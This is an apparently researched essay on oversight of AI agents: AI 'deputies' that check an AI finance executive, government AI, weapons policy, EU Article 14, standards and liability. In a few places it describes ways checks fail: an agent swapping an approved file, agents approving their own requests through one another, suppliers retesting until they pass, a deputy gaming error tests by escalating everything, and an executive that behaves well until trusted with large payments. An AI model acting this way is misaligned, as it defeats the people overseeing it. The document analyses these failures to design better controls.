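Congressional approval of an AI system would be modeled on the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. O'Keefe argues that if one AI system does the work of a whole department, its design matters at least as much as the choice of department head. A hearing can also assess qualities that are hard to define in a statute, such as how a system behaves where the law is unclear. But Congress would approve only the system, so something else would still have to check each action it takes, such as a search or an arrest.

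One objection is that Congress is gridlocked and lacks technical knowledge. O'Keefe proposes a congressional AI office with separate majority and minority staff, and points out that early Congresses decided even the size of soldiers' rations. The office would add expertise but do little to reduce gridlock. Because the ban is the default, a deadlocked Congress would keep out useful systems along with dangerous ones.

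### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe has also argued that government AI agents should follow the law even when an official orders them to break it. Such an agent would act as a check on a human decision-maker, as the two officials who refused to fire Cox did.

O'Keefe now stresses the limits of this idea. Laws have gaps, and an agent that exploits a gap is still following the law. Suppose an AI system combines government databases to find possible crimes and recommend prosecutions. A president could direct it at political opponents and away from allies. Every case might involve a real crime, so an agent that judged each order separately might find nothing to refuse. Only a comparison of who was investigated and who wasn't would reveal the abuse.

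A president could also replace an agent that refuses orders with one that obeys. Congressional approval would make that harder, because the replacement would need approval too. The two proposals therefore work better together than alone.

### Speed, secrecy and legitimacy

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein is less confident that such checks would hold. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that AI will expand presidential power through permanent emergencies, near-total enforcement of the law, mass persuasion, secret military operations and direct control of the bureaucracy.

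The last of these uses the same technique as a checking deputy. Officials could train a model on the president's speeches and orders, then use it to check every government memo against what the president would probably want. To keep the model accurate, they could ask the president about a small sample of decisions. This is close to Christiano's scheme for predicting a treasurer's verdict, but here the president appoints the checker to control everyone else. Rozenshtein suggests that such a system would remove slack and dissent that may protect the country from tyranny.

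Speed makes individual actions hard to check. In one of Rozenshtein's scenarios, a foreign AI system probes the power grid at 3:47 a.m. An American system detects the probe within 30 milliseconds and chooses a counterattack in less than a second. Three minutes after the probe, it has disrupted the other country's air defences. The president learns of this at breakfast, and congressional leaders learn of it from CNN. Approving the system before deployment avoids this problem, but Congress would have to foresee that the system might start a conflict.

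Secrecy makes that harder. Rozenshtein uses the law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for an AI system that nobody can fully explain, inside a programme that few people are allowed to see. The congressional office O'Keefe proposes would have staff with security clearances, but it would still depend heavily on evaluations from the executive branch and outside groups.

The Supreme Court has reasoned that the president should oversee the execution of the laws because the whole nation elects the president. Rozenshtein thinks this argument is poor and warns that it would justify an AI system that applied the president's preferences to millions of decisions. The Court's argument about legitimacy seems stronger against an AI agent that refuses orders than against Congress, because voters elect Congress but not the developers who teach a model what the law means.

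Rozenshtein also considers congressional authorisation, but notes that a president could veto the law requiring it or, if the law passed, interpret it narrowly. Training a model to follow the law is also an unsolved problem.

### Weapons

US policy on autonomous weapons puts most of its checks before deployment. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

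Senior officials must review most such weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding, and these officials all belong to the department that wants the weapon. Some defences against incoming attacks are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. A weapon must operate within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request input from its operator.

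A supplier can act as an outside check by limiting how customers use its model, but they may retaliate. The Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute that O'Keefe links to questions such as whether language models belong in lethal autonomous weapons. In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked the designation.

The commitments on nuclear weapons are stricter. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A defence act passed the next month made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires positive human action.

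The word "informing" matters because a president who acts on a false AI warning is still a human making the decision. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision and provides no way to verify compliance. The president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, and none of these commitments gives anyone a veto. The Air Force's two-person concept restrains the people who handle the weapons but not the president.

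### Microsoft's code and Nadella's brake

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house AI models on 14 September 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. An AI finance executive that followed the code would leave an invoice unpaid rather than split it into payments small enough to avoid review.

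Microsoft's 37-page draft code of conduct is meant to guide models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it appeared. The draft ranks human control first, but even a model that follows it perfectly needs to know which human is in control. If the finance director says "pay" and the treasurer says "wait", the ranking doesn't settle whom to obey.

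In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for controls outside the model to separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it" (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He argued that companies should treat any advanced model as an insider who might make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. He said that an authorised person should always be able to pause a model or shut it down mid-task, that no model should check its own work, and that audits shouldn't depend on the model under review.

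The deputy is also a model, so the brake applies to it. If payments went through whenever the deputy was off, anyone who could stop the deputy could bypass its veto. The gate therefore has to hold payments until the deputy or a replacement is running.

### Dividing powers among agents

Several designs from 2026 build a separation of powers into the software. In the most ambitious, Ruan and Zhang's *AgentCity* (2026), AI agents with different owners vote on rules for their shared work. The rules become smart contracts, programs on a public blockchain that anyone can read. Software enforces the rules, while people judge violations and penalise the owners of agents that misbehave. The agents decide what work to do but can't change the rules used to evaluate them.

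A panel of at least five people can freeze agents, order penalties and amend the basic rules. Nobody with a stake in a participating agent may serve, and a two-thirds majority can take a panel member's deposit as a penalty. If seven members each deposit a seventh of a project's value, an attacker would have to offer five of them more than their deposits, which total 71% of that value. This deters an attacker who expects to gain less than that amount, but not one who could take the project's full value.

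Ruan and Zhang had run only small pilots when they published the design. In their main experiment, then still in progress, a fixed program stands in for the human judges. They concede that the design has no defence left if the panel is compromised and most of the agents are hostile. An earlier paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), proposes requiring independent verification before any irreversible action, but illustrates the idea only with a hypothetical cross-border settlement.

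*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests a more modest division of duties. One part of the system drafts actions, a gate with fixed rules approves or rejects them, another part carries them out, and an auditor reviews the record. Across 313 test cases, this division and a sandbox together reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 98.3% to 7.7%. Without the sandbox, 30.8% succeeded. The full system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks.

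Jing found four faults in the software by running the tests and none by reviewing the design, which is a good reason to be wary of designs that have not been built and tested. In one version, an agent could get a file approved, swap it for another and run the replacement. The tests did not cover collusion between agents, though Jing cites a warning that agents can approve their own requests by passing them through one another.

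People can at least keep control of the rules. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference design for company software, has one person draft each policy and requires two others to sign it, and the agents can't edit it. But an agent that supplies false information will still get a wrong verdict, so the design requires other components to confirm the decisive facts.

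### Who can overrule a block

If nobody can overrule the deputy, it probably has more power than the company meant to give it. A mistaken block could stop the payroll or leave the company's cash in a failing bank. An attacker who took over the deputy could paralyse the company without compromising the executive.

But if the finance director can overrule the veto, it may fail when the company most needs it. In the earlier illustration, the reviewer blocked an average of 4.5 harmful requests per 10,000 actions. If the director released them as often as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, about 3.9 of them would still go ahead. A director who has to read the deputy's reasons would probably do better than a tester clicking through prompts, but a bonus could also give the director a reason to approve harmful requests.

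A compromise is to make overruling possible but harder than blocking. The US Congress can override a president's veto, but only with two thirds of the votes in each chamber. A company could let the deputy block a payment alone and require two people to release it, at least one of whom doesn't report to the finance director. The delay does little harm when the payment is for an invoice.

In a bank run, the delay could cost the company its cash, so the treasurer may need the power to act alone. That power should expire unless someone else renews it. Rozenshtein suggests a similar limit of 30 or 60 days for presidential emergencies, because surveillance and other powers introduced in a crisis tend to outlast it.

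Who should have the final say also depends on who bears the loss. If the owner of a small firm ignores the deputy and sends 400,000 euros to a new account, the owner is risking their own money, and there is little reason to let software forbid it. But if the money belongs to clients, or the action is an arrest, the people at risk need someone outside the organisation, such as a court, to have the final say, even though a court may take weeks to lift a mistaken block.

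## Writing the role into standards and law

"Guardian agent", the market's newest label for an AI checker, doesn't specify what the checker can do. In *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*, the research firm Gartner defines guardian agents as "AI designed to monitor other AI". Its examples include an agent that finds a bank's customers the best loan and one that tells parents whether a teenage driver has arrived safely. Gartner expects guardian agents to begin with quality control, move on to observing and explaining other systems, and only later shut down a rogue one. Gartner sets no test for using the name, so a product at any of these stages could adopt it.

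### A model specification

A standard for checking deputies would have to replace the label with terms that an outsider can verify. For the company in the invoice example, they might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Term | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Scope | The deputy reviews every payment above 10,000 euros, every payment to an account used for less than thirty days, and every change to the vendor register. |
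| Evidence | It reads the invoice, the purchase order, the register with its history, and the bank's name check directly, without relying on the executive's summary. |
| Powers | It can approve, block or escalate. The gate holds a blocked order unless two authorised people release it, one of whom doesn't report to the finance director. |
| Independence | It misses fewer than 5% of the executive's own past mistakes. |
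| Miss rate | It misses fewer than 1% of planted frauds of each listed kind. |
| False-block rate | It blocks fewer than 2% of good payments. |
| Escalation | It escalates any payment to a new account that nobody has confirmed by phone, and no more than 3% of other good payments. |
| Time limit | It decides within 30 seconds, and the treasurer decides within one working day. If time runs out, the order stays on hold. |
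| Records | The software stores the order, evidence, verdict, reasons, model versions and any override where neither AI system can edit them. |
| Retesting | The company repeats the tests every year, and whenever either model, the deputy's instructions or an evidence source changes. |

Without the limit on escalation, a deputy could pass both error tests by sending every payment to the treasurer unchecked, since it would never miss a fraud or block an honest supplier.

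The specification also has to set the size of the tests. For 95% confidence, the deputy would have to catch all 300 planted frauds of each kind and all 59 of the executive's past mistakes, and block no more than 12 of 1,000 good payments. A company with a new executive may not know of 59 mistakes, in which case it should record the deputy's independence as untested rather than assume it.

A supplier could cheat by repeating the test until its deputy passed. A deputy with a true miss rate of 1% would probably fail a single test of 300 frauds, but over 14 attempts with fresh frauds, it would have about an even chance of passing at least once. The standard should therefore make suppliers report every attempt. The test would also fail many good deputies, since one with a miss rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time. A larger test that allowed a few misses would be fairer but would need many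 more planted frauds.

### When the evidence is missing

A deputy might search a list of accounts linked to fraud and find no entry for the supplier's new account. That is reassuring only if the search worked and the list is reasonably complete. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes a "behavior contract" under which the software marks each required piece of evidence as found, not found, stale, or unavailable because the lookup failed. If a required item is stale or unavailable, the agent must name it and either withhold its decision or escalate. The contract must also specify in advance whether "not found" is reassuring, since that depends on how much the source covers.

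Song also wants an agent to pass all of several repeated trials of each safety scenario, because the same model can answer the same case differently. A deputy that blocks a particular fraud 95% of the time would block it in five straight trials only 77% of the time. Testing each scenario separately also matters for updates. In Song's example, a new version raises overall accuracy from 86% to 91% but starts to fail a compliance rule 4% of the time, and someone who looked only at the average would approve the update.

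Many changes in an agent's behaviour originate outside the team that runs it, as when a provider retires a model or another department revises a policy. Song gives each rule a permanent number so that the company can rerun the same tests after such a change and see which rule now fails. The method is sensible, but Song illustrates it with constructed examples and doesn't measure whether it reduces failures.

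### The check before a stock trade

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule of this kind for US stock markets, Rule 15c3-5, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection.

*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's controls to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't loosen them to get a large order through. A broker may let a customer run some of the regulatory checks if the customer is also a registered broker and knows the end client better, but the first broker remains responsible.

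The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, says in its *Market Access Rule* guidance that periodic testing of the controls is the basis for that certificate.

The SEC could standardise this check because the job is narrow. An order arrives in a fixed format, and the broker already knows the customer's credit limit, so a program can compare the two without understanding why the customer wants to trade. Every order must go through a broker to reach the exchange, so the SEC can make an identifiable party responsible for the check. Rejecting a good order usually does little harm, because the customer can correct it and send it again. The rule also lets brokers set the exact limits and requires only that the controls be "reasonably designed".

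A regulator could require the same kind of check for an AI finance executive's payment limits and duplicate invoices, but not for whether the supplier's email is honest. An engineer can read the limits in a broker's program and see what it will reject, but nobody can read a language model to see how it will judge an email. A standard for deputies therefore has to specify results, such as a maximum miss rate, which the SEC's rule didn't have to do.

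### Two firms, one model

Independence is the hardest of these terms to standardise, because existing definitions describe organisations and not their errors. In the engineering standard IEEE 1012, technical independence means the people who check a system didn't help develop it. Managerial independence means a separate organisation decides what to check and how, and financial independence means the developer doesn't control the checkers' budget.

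Two firms can meet all three criteria and still build the executive and the deputy on the same licensed model, because, as Ghanem points out, the criteria were designed for people. Engineers in separate firms do much of their thinking separately, but when both firms license the same model, much of their products' judgement comes from that model.

Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems may share:

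- training data
- the base model
- the training procedure and vendor
- tools and instructions
- the method of checking
- whatever they check against, such as a written rule

Choosing another vendor changes the third and only part of the second, so the model specification requires testing the deputy on the executive's own mistakes rather than simply requiring a different supplier. The IEEE criteria still help in choosing who runs the tests, since an examiner whose budget depends on the supplier has a reason to be lenient.

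### Which actions still need a person

A standard also has to say which actions an AI checker may approve without a person. Ghanem proposes five levels of autonomy for AI systems that work on software security, and they fit a finance department reasonably well:

| Level | Who decides | Finance example |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | A person acts, perhaps with information from the machine. | The treasurer makes a payment on the bank's website. |
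| L1, advisory | The machine proposes, and a person decides and acts. | The executive suggests that an email is genuine, and the treasurer investigates. |
| L2, approved autonomy | The machine acts after a person approves that action. | The executive pays 400,000 euros to a new account. |
| L3, bounded autonomy | The machine acts within limits that a person has set. The person can halt it and audits a sample. | The executive pays 200 euros to an account the company has used for years. |
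| L4, full autonomy | The machine acts, and people learn of it afterwards, if at all. | The executive compiles a weekly spending report. |

The highest permitted level depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, whether a person has time to review the action, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the inputs. The 400,000 euro payment could do serious harm, can't be reversed, and leaves time for a phone call, so Ghanem's rules allow L2 at most, however good the deputy is. If nobody could check the account independently, the rules would allow only L1.

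In this framework, some decisions always belong to people, including whether to change the machine's limits, replace a model or disable a control.

Ghanem separates three human roles that people tend to merge under the phrase "human oversight". An *operator* approves individual actions and needs enough time and information to judge them. An operator without these, Ghanem writes, "is not oversight and should not be counted as such". A *supervisor* sets the limits within which the machine acts alone, watches it work and can stop it. An *accountable owner* decides what the system is for, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the results at every level. In the example, the treasurer is the operator, and the board's audit committee might name one of its members as the owner.

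That condition limits how far a company can apply L2. If a company makes hundreds of large payments a day, then under Ghanem's rules a person must review them all, but Ghanem also warns that approving so many actions turns review into a formality. The company would need to hire more operators or make more of its payments reversible, for example by agreeing a delay with its bank.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

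The EU's AI Act puts people in charge of oversight by name. Its Article 14, reproduced with the 2026 amendments in the European Commission's *Article 14*, says that "natural persons" must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. It then lists five things that these people must be able to do. An AI checker could help with most of them:

| What people must be able to do | How an AI checker could help |
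|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Flag unusual behaviour |
| Remain aware that they may rely on its output too much | Very little, since an approval from the checker may make them rely on it more |
| Interpret the output correctly | Show the records behind it |
| Ignore, override or reverse the output | Hold the output until a person has decided |
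| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Trigger the stop when nobody is watching |

In each row the ability belongs to a person, so a system with only an AI overseer would not comply. But Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, not a person's approval of every action. It also allows the provider to build some of the oversight measures into the system. An AI deputy could be one of those measures if people can understand what it does, overrule it and stop the whole system. That seems the natural reading, although courts won't be able to test it until the duty applies.

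Under the stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. An AI checker can't be one of the two. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, including in some of the cases where a false match does the most damage.

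The two people needn't be very independent either. They may work for the same organisation, and one may be the person who operates the system, according to a recital of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that they must catch. If each person missed errors as often as Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands, about three quarters of errors would get past both, even if their mistakes were independent.

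The invoice case probably falls outside Article 14. The Act's main list of high-risk uses covers areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not supplier payments. The same company would have to comply with Article 14 if it used an AI executive to screen job applicants.

The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

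### Standards still in draft

Article 14 specifies what people must be able to do but not how a company can show that they can. European standards are supposed to fill that gap. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission cited the first standard for the AI Act, on quality management, in October 2026.

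The standard on human oversight is at an earlier stage. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the draft in August 2026 as Part 3 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. The draft has clauses on how quickly a person must react, what to do when people can't intervene in time, how to handle overload, and how to test for automation bias. It sorts oversight measures into reviews after the event, interventions triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring, but has no category for approval before each action. The clauses on biometric identification come closest to an approval gate. They cover technical ways to prevent the use of unreviewed matches and ways to keep the reviewers independent.

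In October 2025, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure to speed up delayed AI standards. If the response to a draft is positive, they skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. If they use this procedure for the oversight draft, an objection that it lacks approval gates could wait until after publication. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness about how these organisations work.

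The international counterpart would bind companies even less. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is draft guidance for organisations of all types, so it can explain good practice but isn't something a supplier can pass or fail.

Another EU text, a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, comes closer to assigning the roles around a checker. Under it, developers should allocate four responsibilities for serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that whoever holds these responsibilities must get suitable staff, money, information and computing power. A standard for deputies should copy that requirement, because an audit committee can't supervise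 without access to the logs. However, the code assigns duties within AI developers and doesn't set a test for checkers that their customers install.

### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI asks organisations to define points at which a person must approve an agent's action. The triggers are high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. The invoice meets at least the first two. In a case study, IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, adds that off switches should run outside the agent so that it can't tamper with them.

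At a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, researchers, companies and government bodies worked out ten principles for managing agents. In the principle on human oversight, they accepted that nobody can approve every action in a long chain, and they allowed a mix of approval points, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. Under the same principle, an agent should get more autonomy only after it has performed reliably.

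Earned autonomy suits the finance executive, but it needs a definition of reliable performance. A record of 10,000 payments without a complaint could mean that the executive is honest or that the deputy caught its mistakes. Before relaxing any limit, the company should count all the bad payments the executive proposed, including those the deputy blocked. It should also watch for an executive that behaves well on small payments until it gets access to large ones.

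In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a general framework for managing AI risk, organised around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Song notes that it doesn't prescribe an engineering process. In 2025, NIST's AI centre published work on testing whether attackers can hijack AI agents. In March 2026, companies answered NIST's questions about agent security, and Anthropic and Perplexity warned of approval fatigue in their responses. The hijacking research is directly relevant to the thief's email, but testing whether an agent resists an attack doesn't show whether a second system would stop it.

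### Who pays for a wrong approval

Suppose the deputy approves the 400,000 euro payment and the money goes to a thief. The company may seek compensation from the operator of the executive, the supplier of the deputy, and the person named as overseer.

A company that operates the executive itself will find it hard to blame the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a Canadian case, *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blycha and colleagues also argue that an operator can't escape liability by calling an agent's behaviour unpredictable. Negligence generally requires that someone could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about, and published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions. An outside firm that ran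 the executive for the company would face the same argument.

The supplier's position depends largely on the contract. A promise that the deputy misses fewer than 1% of frauds is hard to enforce after a single theft, because a deputy that meets that rate still misses some frauds. The log is better evidence. If it shows that the deputy approved the payment without opening the vendor register, the supplier has broken a specific term, whatever the miss rate was. Lawyers should care more about the specification's requirements for evidence and holds than about its error rates, which are more useful to buyers and insurers.

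A supplier may also face claims that don't depend on its contract. In *Mobley v Workday*, a US federal court let a case continue on the claim that a company whose AI screened job applicants had acted as the employer's agent, but it didn't decide whether the company was liable. The supplier of a deputy that decides on a company's behalf might face a similar argument. The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes into account a product's foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale, but it compensates people, not companies, so the company couldn't use it to recover the 400,000 euros.

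Regulators may sue as well. On 16 November 2026, California filed a case alleging that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If the court rules on what counts as adequate monitoring, companies that run AI executives will know better what a court expects from a checker.

Blycha and colleagues call it an open question whether operators should be strictly liable, which would make them pay even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, the victim would not have to work out which of two AI systems made the mistake. Blycha and colleagues worry, however, that operators would carry a risk they have no practical way to manage or insure. They propose a legal registry that ties each AI agent to an identified person or company. A registry would help a supplier cheated by an unknown agent find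 out whom to sue, but in the invoice case everyone already knows who owns the two systems.

The treasurer, as the named overseer, could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Under the SEC's rule, a broker that delegates a check remains responsible for it, and its chief executive signs the certificate. The same approach would make the accountable owner responsible for the deputy's approvals, including those the treasurer never saw. The treasurer would be responsible only for payments the deputy escalated in time for the treasurer to phone the supplier.
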